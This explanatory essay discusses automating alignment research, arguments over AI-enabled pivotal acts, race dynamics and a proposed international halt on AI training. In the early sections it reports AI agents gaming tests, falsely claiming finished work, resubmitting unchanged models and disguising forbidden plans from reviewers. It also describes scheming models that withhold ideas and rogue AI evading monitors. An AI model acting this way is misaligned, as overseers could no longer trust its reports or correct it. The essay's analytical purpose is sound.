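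Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can recognize a picture of a bus, for example, even though hardly anyone could define what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is also systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment reveals about a future AI and combining the results of many such experiments into one verdict.

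The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He is fairly optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophers and futurists do this kind of work, and they still disagree about a great deal. In alignment, it includes working out which dangers to expect and whether an overall safety plan makes sense. Einstein's theory of relativity is not conceptual in this sense, because although it transformed physicists' concepts, they could test its predictions.

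Scientists have often believed wrong ideas for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists generally believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm. If researchers are equally wrong about whether a superintelligence is safe, they may find out only after somebody has deployed it.

AI-written research could contain errors that are harder to catch than those in human research. One reason is that developers train AI partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 research results are sound, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the sound ones and 5 percent of the flawed ones. They approve 90 sound results and 45 flawed ones, so a third of what they approve is wrong. If training makes the flawed results persuasive enough to pass half the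 time, that share rises to 83 percent, and it stays the same even if the AI produces ten times as many results.

AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. They also cite the developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but that may change as the tasks get harder to check.

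Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose developers initially think there is a 50 percent chance that Agent 1 is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But the same agent wrote them all, and they may all rest on one theory of how AI agents behave. If there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is false and the papers therefore worthless, the probability of scheming is about 5 percent. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about shared assumptions that nobody has noticed, since developers could correct for the ones they knew about.

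### The case that the loop can work

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike for an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He considers this a better target than aligning a superintelligence directly. If people can do that, they should also be able to build this much weaker system, and they might manage to build it even if they can't align a superintelligence directly.

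He would begin by automating the experimental research, because people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. The automated researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate research. They might keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use that AI to reach the same results. Or they might plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether listening to two AI systems debate helps people find them. The methods that did best would help people judge conceptual research.

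People can also base their trust on how an AI came to produce its work. An employer who reviews a programmer's code may catch only innocent mistakes, but that is enough if she has good reason to believe he isn't hiding deliberate ones. Researchers could look for similar reasons to trust an AI by studying how its behaviour generalizes. For example, they could train it on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will also do well on problems too hard for them to mark.

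A scheming AI would ruin this last kind of evidence, because it could do honest work on problems people can check to gain their trust on problems they can't. It could also hold back good ideas. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research won't be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and resemble present models. If they are schemers, developers might detect this and train it out of them. As a last resort, developers could limit a schemer to research they can check very strictly, though Carlsmith says this prospect should scare us.

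Bowkis and colleagues doubt that an AI's good behaviour on checkable tasks reveals enough about how it will do on uncheckable ones, even when the AI isn't scheming. To know whether its skill carries over to a task, researchers need to measure how well it does that task, which they can't do when the task is uncheckable. Debate and similar methods break a hard question into easier ones, but some of those still require judgement. Existing methods also lack a way to combine the answers when they are uncertain and depend on one another.

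A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that AI companies can fall back on objective measures of capability, such as revenue, but have no equivalent for alignment. A company can also try again after a failed training run, having lost only money, but a mistake in a safety case might leave nobody able to try again. Carlsmith accepts much of this argument.

Bowkis and colleagues also want experiments much like the one with the physicists, using questions that experts can answer and other people can't. Such experiments could show that a method helps people judge work beyond their own ability. They would be weaker evidence that it helps with work beyond anybody's ability, and a safety case for a superintelligence is likely to depend on some work of that kind.

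### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the part of the loop that is easiest to check. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests, each with several public tests. For each failure, five AI researchers based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small language model. Each AI researcher read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores and tried again. The AI researchers could also read one another's results.

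Several rules made it hard to improve the scores without improving the model. The AI researchers never saw the test questions, and they weren't allowed to have the small model copy a better-behaved one. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every test score to get above zero. The team also threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the AI researchers hadn't known about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in some runs on flattery, the AI researchers closed only about a quarter of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

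For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and all had published on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

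Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The AI's result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about two points, the top one would look about five points better than it was. The study is stronger evidence that AI can search through many ideas cheaply (about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person) than that it has better ideas.

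Monitoring also caught the AI researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which one of them called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other attempts, the AI tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The cheating didn't affect the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that their AI researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

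In another experiment, which came close to one turn of the loop, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet used only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

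This work is still far from aligning a superintelligence. People had already identified the ten failures and built tests for them, but a superintelligence's most important failure may be one nobody has seen. Some failures may also appear only when an AI works on its own for days. An AI researcher can make 96 half-hour attempts in two days, but the same number of five-day attempts would take more than a year. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. They also didn't check whether their improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

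AI did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model's data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to cover its own model use, and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference submissions.

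The graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' own early ideas. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and spent less than half of their $3,000. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never found a new one. It eventually argued that no such detector could exist, which one grader called a huge leap.

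Encouragingly, the agents didn't try to pass off bad results as good ones. They also had AI reviewers, which caught many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, when they should have started again. Better AI reviewers might help with the evaluation problem, but this study can't show whether these ones recognize good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

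Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar weaknesses, but they had not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5. Their results don't rule out that AI will soon do this kind of research well, but they suggest that success at improving a known score is poor evidence of success at conceptual research, the part of alignment that Carlsmith and Bowkis worry about most.

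*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's post on how AI contributes to its own work, announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

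OpenAI reported that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing. The intern is also meant for AI research in general, so it could speed up the development of more capable AI at least as much as alignment research.

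### Whether a solution would be a pivotal act

Even if the loop succeeds and one laboratory learns how to align a superintelligence, rivals that don't use its method could still build an unaligned one. In the earlier illustration, twenty developers each had a 10 percent chance of building an unaligned AGI, and the chance that at least one would do so was 88 percent. If all twenty adopted a method that cut each developer's risk to 1 percent, that chance would fall to 18 percent. If five of them didn't adopt it, the chance would be 49 percent.

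How many developers adopt the method probably depends on how much work and time it takes. Most would want one that took as little work as Sonnet's 2,400 examples, since customers prefer AI that does what they ask. They would be much less keen on one that added a year of testing while a competitor was six months behind. Some might also wrongly believe that their own methods were good enough.

A convincing solution that was easy to adopt could therefore be a pivotal act in Arbital's sense, though not in the narrower sense of *AGI Ruin*. It probably wouldn't be a weak pivotal act either, because an alignment MVP would have to match the best human researchers, and Yudkowsky was already worried about a purely mathematical AI at Einstein's level.

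The laboratory could also use its aligned AI to stop the remaining developers or protect against them. The alignment research would then be preparation for another pivotal act, and Yudkowsky would have the laboratory attempt that act first. The research matters more if, as Christiano believes, many smaller contributions can be enough, because it then doesn't have to determine the outcome by itself.

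Carlsmith doesn't expect automated research to remove the need for restraint. Even with an alignment MVP, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush the remaining work while AI was rapidly making itself more capable. If the research went badly, it could still produce evidence of the danger that gives people a reason to hold back. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, and for mandatory safety rules, on the same weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

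## Objections to planning for one decisive act

A task could pass every technical test and still be bad to plan for. Andrew Critch wants the world to stop reckless AGI projects, but he thinks a laboratory that intends to stop them by force does harm long before it has an AGI. Paul Christiano goes further and denies that a single decisive act is needed.

### What the intention does to a laboratory

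Critch made his case in two forum posts in 2022. The first is about plans to use an AGI to shut down all other AGI projects "forcibly", by which he means violating other people's property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to. This includes acts that need not injure anyone, such as sabotage or spreading large amounts of machine-written propaganda to get competitors closed by legal means.

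Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AGI laboratories should do this. Others made jokes about it that were hard to tell from serious proposals, and he thought these could frighten people who didn't realize the speaker was exaggerating.

A laboratory planning a pivotal act would need staff who could tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust other institutions, which would then stop cooperating. As the laboratory grew and its staff knew one another less well, they would start to suspect colleagues with more ordinary opinions of wanting to betray the plan. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence. Critch also asks how a chief executive could trust such people. Someone willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also steal a copy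 of the AGI and use it against the laboratory.

Rivals would hear of the plan, if only because staff change jobs. They would fear for their property, and perhaps for their safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong. Critch expects frightened rivals to take more risks to develop powerful AI first, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own.

These are predictions, and no laboratory is known to have tested them. Critch was relieved that the leading laboratories didn't seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. Armies and intelligence services do keep their staff loyal while preparing hostile acts, but they have a government's authority, which a private laboratory would lack.

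The predictions also apply only to forcible acts. A laboratory that planned to emulate researchers, or to give away a cheap alignment method, wouldn't need hostile staff. Keeping a forcible plan secret would delay rivals' fear, but it would give the laboratory's staff more reason to distrust one another.

### Whether technologists have to do it themselves

Critch thinks the usual argument for a forcible act is also fallacious. He shares the fear of what rival projects might build, but denies that the first group with a safe AGI should therefore use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. Before a company has an AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in them, and they could then help bring in regulation.

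John Wentworth replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. People know what a plague looks like, researchers had demonstrated frightening results, and there were plenty of ideas for regulation, but the world had not banned the research. The dangers of AI are harder to see, and there is far more money in AI. Another commenter thought governments might respond differently to a demonstration that an AI could overthrow them, because governments protect their own power more reliably than they protect the public.

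Wentworth's other complaint was that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them to the drawbacks of acting together. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for hostile reactions. Critch answered that Wentworth was ignoring the harm done by the years of intending the act that would have to come before it. If "multiple" means at least two, and a unilateral act had a 10 percent chance of success, a joint one would have at most a 0.1 percent chance. That is a very confident claim about politics, and Wentworth gave no estimate of either chance.

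An engineer in the same discussion doubted that one team could carry out a pivotal act, at least quickly and in secret. In this engineer's experience, thinking of a solution is less than 1 percent of the work of building a new hardware system, and most of the rest is finding out why the system doesn't work. The team would need new factories and billions of dollars, and its technicians might leak the secret. Even before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive. Someone replied that molecular machines could copy themselves, as living things do, but the engineer pointed out that the team would still have to build the first one. These obstacles don't make a pivotal act impossible, but an AGI that finds a plan in an afternoon may need years to carry it out, during which other people can notice and intervene.

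Critch wants humanity to be able to disable AI hardware in emergencies, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet, but he objects to AGI developers preparing that capability.

### Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes

In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of direction, which he calls a pivotal outcome. If many people and institutions each bring about part of it, he calls their combined work a pivotal process.

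Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and devices around the world can shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in their own territories. Critch admits that the example would need a lot more detail to make humanity safe, but asks readers to ignore this because he is interested in how the outcome comes about.

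He thinks the process is safer because it changes the world a piece at a time, and more practical because the participants wouldn't alarm everyone by preparing to transform the world alone. He grants that coordinating many actors is usually harder, and he doesn't predict that they will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than it was because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such acts are, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch made it more specific.

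This is a strong reply to the example. If every country but one agreed to the monitoring, the others would still have to force the last one to comply or accept a gap in coverage. A process can therefore include forcible acts. But it matters who uses the force, just as it matters whether a police officer or a neighbour breaks down a door. Critch's main concern was that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones to use it.

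Commenters also asked whether the devices could recognize a rogue AI. If they monitored a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, they would shut down a thousand computers a day that had no rogue AI on them. A less sensitive detector would avoid these mistakes but might miss a rogue AI that was trying to look normal. Even accurate detectors, if never updated, would have to recognize newer AI systems that their designers had never tested them on. If engineers updated them, a rogue AI could attack the engineers or corrupt the updates. One commenter suggested having people review each alarm, which would prevent many mistakes but give the rogue AI more time.

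A single institution would face the same problem, so it isn't an objection to processes in particular. A process might have an advantage, because an AI that fooled one country's detectors might not fool another's. But the AI might need only one country with bad detectors.

### Bensinger's replies

Rob Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as another option, and agreed that people should choose a process if it turned out to be most likely to succeed. But he objected to searching only for processes. He guessed that something more local and act-like would be necessary, even if it was less extreme than destroying everyone's GPUs. He also thought the problem was already so hard that people shouldn't rule out some possible solutions in advance.

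Bensinger worried that a plan with many actors and steps would be hard to analyse. The extra steps could hide the part that was supposed to save the world, along with its flaws, and committees could delay a promising project until it was too late. These problems are more serious if every participant is essential. If a plan needs ten institutions and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing its part, the plan has only about a 35 percent chance of working. If any seven of the ten are enough, the chance rises to about 99 percent. Critch's process therefore looks good if the institutions can replace one another, but Bensinger's worry is justified if each has something the others need and cannot get elsewhere.

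Critch claimed that a process is safer, but Bensinger replied that "safer" can mean less likely to *cause* a disaster or less likely to be *followed* by one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests for the virus. This reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but he thinks the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act avoids causing a disaster through the attempt, but a rival may still cause a disaster. Bensinger supported slowing down the whole field, but he feared that slowing down a careful project already building an AGI might make it run out of time or cut corners on safety.

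This distinction is useful, but it doesn't show which choice is better. Suppose an attempted act has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise succeeds. Refusing to attempt it is worse if the chance of catastrophe without the act is 60 percent, and better if it is 20 percent. Bensinger and Critch disagree about how much the rest of the world could do in the meantime, which determines the chance of catastrophe without the act.

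Bensinger also worried about stigma. Critch had written that a laboratory planning a pivotal act would attract people who think like "villains", a word he took from Wentworth, who advises people to identify as villains because fictional heroes never sacrifice one bystander to save ten. Bensinger argued that people should be able to discuss pivotal acts openly even if there was only a 10 percent chance that humanity would need one, because otherwise somebody might have to improvise one at the last minute.

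One commenter thought acts planned as pivotal had only a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger thought processes had similarly low odds, but he told the commenter he would encourage people to take them seriously anyway if his opponents did the same for acts.

Bensinger makes a good case for free discussion, but he doesn't answer most of Critch's objections to a laboratory planning a pivotal act. Scholars can study how a nuclear war might start without working for anybody who intends to start one. The blogger Scott Alexander took a position in between. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act isn't necessarily a good idea, but thought that good people who happened to be able to perform one should maybe do it. This rule would avoid most of the problems with staff and partners, because nobody would have to recruit for it. But an unprepared team would have little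 time to check its AI, and Bensinger wanted laboratories to think about the possibility much earlier.

### Many contributions instead of one

Christiano objects to the concept itself, including its peaceful versions. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI can make a catastrophe less likely by advancing alignment research and by convincingly demonstrating how dangerous unaligned AI is. It can also consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

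"Free energy" here means opportunities nobody has taken yet, such as badly protected computers or easy profits. If aligned AI systems have already secured those computers and earned those profits, a rogue AI has fewer opportunities to grow. None of these contributions has to be decisive. For example, if each of the three cut the remaining risk by 30 percent, together they would reduce it from 50 percent to about 17 percent. Someone who required each contribution to be enough by itself might reject all three.

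Christiano expects AI to improve fairly gradually. He thinks that by the time any system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other systems would have either transformed research or killed people in "more boring ways". Aligned AI would therefore have a chance to contribute before anyone had the power to perform Yudkowsky's kind of act. If capability instead jumped suddenly, most of the opportunities for explosive growth would still be open to the first very powerful AI.

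A commenter argued that careful people might leave open many of the opportunities that an unaligned AI could exploit. They may not trust even an aligned AI to secure their nuclear weapons. The only effective defence against hostile nanotechnology might be to release other nanomachines, which could harm wildlife and cross borders without permission. Some opportunities are also useless to anyone who wants people to survive. For instance, an unaligned AI might want to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and an aligned AI could not pre-empt this by removing the oxygen first, because that would also kill people.

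Another commenter concluded that using up some of this free energy might require something much like a pivotal act, and that the choice between the two strategies might mainly depend on this. This seems right. Christiano's contributions can add up if most dangerous opportunities are ones that a company or government would willingly take, but if even one is both catastrophic and unacceptable to use, somebody has to prevent rogue AI from reaching it.

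Christiano also expects states to see a forcible act as a threat to their existence. He thinks choosing such an act over ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about how governments work, and Yudkowsky doesn't seem to him to know enough about governments to justify that confidence. Christiano accepts that a suitable policy change would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives survival. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that his low estimate of survival already reflects his low opinion of governments.

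### A neat problem in place of a messy one

A commenter on Raemon's post about the meaning of "pivotal act" thought people would do better to stop using the term. The commenter called it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy, ambiguous problem with a tidy but harder one. In this case, the messy problem is reducing the danger from AI, and the tidy one is finding a single act that prevents the catastrophe. People can brainstorm vivid answers to the tidy problem, such as nanobots that destroy GPUs, but it may have no workable answer even if the messy problem does.

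The commenter compared AI to a nuclear power station. Engineers make power stations safe mainly by changing many parts of the system a little and adding layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't lead to another. If a station has four independent layers and each fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in ten thousand. Engineers rely on this more than on preparing for heroics, although commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down.

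The commenter also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Bensinger regarded this as weak evidence, because AGI is a new kind of event and heroes could be needed now even if they have been rare in history. He thought concrete plans look harder than vague ones only because people can see what is wrong with them. The comparison with a power station also has a weakness, because the protection from each layer multiplies only if the layers fail independently, and a superintelligence might get through all of them in the same way.

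Because better-aligned systems may also be better products, the commenter expected market forces to push developers towards some parts of alignment without any plan, though not necessarily far enough to make AI safe. Another comment complained that the concept of a pivotal act leaves no room for a process that gets a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously.

Suppose that such a process makes a fifth of the remaining careless developers careful each year, starting with the twenty in the earlier illustration, and that careful developers pose no risk. The chance that at least one developer builds an unaligned AGI would fall from 88 percent to 81 percent if AGI arrived after one year, to about 50 percent after five years and to about 20 percent after ten. The process would therefore achieve little within Yudkowsky's window of at most two years, but a great deal over ten.

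Raemon was sympathetic to dropping the term but wanted to keep the question behind it, which is how a set of plans would end the period of danger. Many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't end it even if all of them succeeded. The commenter agreed that this was worth asking. The question can be asked without assuming that one act will provide the whole answer, so the objection is stronger against Arbital's all-or-nothing category than against the demand that a strategy be enough to end the danger.

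### When the most optimistic laboratory decides

If several laboratories can perform a pivotal act, it will happen if just one of them decides it should. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this is a problem even if all of them care only about the common good. Each estimates how good the act would be, and some estimates are too high. If any laboratory can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the act happens, however many others disagree.

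In their model, an initiative has a true value *V*, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each of *N* actors estimates *V* with an independent random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*, the probability that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then has a 16 percent chance of going ahead. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent.

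Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so, but Austin was the one who expected "a few rabbits" to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Laboratories considering a pivotal act could easily misjudge whether their own AI is aligned well enough, and the first to act may well be the one that has most overestimated its AI's alignment.

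Actors can avoid the unilateralist's curse by being less willing to act alone, which Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity. They can do this by sharing and discussing evidence, but a laboratory with a secret plan can't. It could still ask what it would believe if every other laboratory had considered the same question and decided against acting. In one version of the model, a lone actor should act whenever it estimates the act's value to be above 0, but a group of four does best if each member acts only when its estimate is above 1.

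The curse is reversed if every actor has a veto, because the most pessimistic one then decides. With the same errors, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of twenty actors would veto an initiative whose true value is +1. So a pivotal process that needed everyone's consent would probably fail even if it was a good idea and everyone meant well.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that the world has too little unilateral action. It notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. But people who thought Semmelweis was wrong could ignore him, whereas they might not survive a mistaken pivotal act. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people can develop their views independently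 and still act together.

The unilateralist's curse affects peaceful acts as well as forcible ones. A laboratory that published a faulty alignment method could do great harm if others trusted the method. The danger may be smaller than the model predicts, though, because laboratories read much of the same research, so their errors aren't independent.

### A race between two equal laboratories

A credible plan for a pivotal act could make rivals race even if nobody carried it out. The following illustration uses invented numbers and adapts a model from an online forum. The model's author used a computer to do the algebra and had not checked the results carefully.

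Two equally capable laboratories each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If either races, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which is worth −1 to each laboratory. If there is no disaster, one laboratory wins and gets 0.5, while the other gets −0.5. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

A laboratory that races alone can expect 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the one that holds back can expect 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.2 = −0.6. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, so each can expect −0.2 from the risk of disaster. The table lists the first laboratory's expected result, then the second's.

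| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 0, 0 | −0.6, 0.2 |
| **First races** | 0.2, −0.6 | −0.2, −0.2 |

Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets it 0.2 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −0.2 instead of −0.6 if the other races. So both race and get −0.2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back.

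The result changes if winning matters less. If the winner gets only 0.1 and the loser −0.1, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.12. Neither laboratory then wants to race if it expects the other to hold back. If it expects the other to race, it still prefers racing, because −0.2 is better than −0.28. Each should hold back if it is more than 40 percent confident that the other will. With a 20 percent risk of disaster, a laboratory gains by racing alone only if the prize exceeds 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

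A plan for a pivotal act can give laboratories more reason to race to build advanced AI, because winning is worth more and losing is worse if the winner intends to take control of all further AI development. The plan affects rivals only if they find out about it and believe it, but the laboratory that made it has more reason to race either way.

The model also contains an argument in favour of pivotal acts. The 20 percent risk assumes that the winner immediately stops the loser from building an AGI. If the winner couldn't, and each laboratory's AGI had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the risk when both raced would be 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent. So if a race is going to happen anyway, a successful pivotal act makes it less dangerous. But without a pivotal act, and with a prize of 0.1, each laboratory would do better to hold back even if the other raced, because −0.28 is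 better than −0.36. In this example, planning for a pivotal act therefore also makes a race more likely.

Announcing a plan needn't have this effect if the act would leave rivals about as well off as the winner. Alexander argued that good people should be equally happy for any other good person to build the decisive AGI, and so needn't race one another. Competitors would have less to fear from losing to a laboratory that promised to give its alignment method to everyone and claim no power over anyone. But they would have to trust the promise, and they would have little reason to trust a laboratory that had secretly planned to destroy their hardware.

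## An international halt as a task people could do without AI

Laboratories wouldn't have to trust one another's promises if governments stopped all of them at once. That would be an enormous task, but people could attempt it without an AGI, so nobody would have to align one first. In the earlier notation, C_p would be below C_h. The search for a pivotal act began from the assumption that people couldn't do this.

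### Why Yudkowsky ruled it out, and what changed

In an online discussion in September 2021, someone asked Yudkowsky whether he was pessimistic mainly for technical reasons or because people coordinate badly. He said the reasons were technical, and that even a handful of major governments couldn't stop someone else from building an AGI within three months to two years unless they were willing to start nuclear wars. The questioner thought this was a failure to coordinate, since humanity as a whole could decide not to build the AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been considering a world of telepaths. He had written fiction about a society that shut down progress in its computer industry, but he didn't believe Earth would ever do that.

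Another participant suggested encouraging public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky asked what the extra months or years would accomplish if everyone still died at the end. He also doubted that anyone could steer the fear, and thought officials might use it to argue that their own government had to build AGI first. Someone pointed out that public opposition had probably slowed human genetic engineering by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that nobody had steered that opposition, and that it blocked good uses as well as bad. At Critch's prompting, he later added that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try.

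In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky changed course and called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. MIRI made an international halt its main policy objective the same year and explained the decision in a strategy update. It had previously placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, because an international agreement would so obviously be difficult.

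MIRI made the change partly because it had lost hope in the alternative. It had already concluded in 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

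MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to do so. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes MIRI as more hopeful about agreements between governments only "relatively speaking". So Yudkowsky's opinion of governments needn't have risen much for MIRI to rank a halt above its other plans. One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities. She expected more from research that could support safety standards and influence decision-makers at the laboratories than from regulation in the next one to three years.

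If governments weren't ready to halt AI development, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to later stop a dangerous project or the whole field.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers published a detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They imagine a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are close to the limits of the window that Yudkowsky described in 2021.

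The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training runs of up to 10²² FLOP need no permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must hand over the code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

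Many existing models were trained with more computation than this limit allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training it, so they set the limit low to leave room for error.

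People could evade a limit on training by training in secret, so the draft also covers hardware. Within 120 days, each country must find and register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners may keep their chips, but only in facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the main limit with a smaller, unregistered cluster would be impractical.

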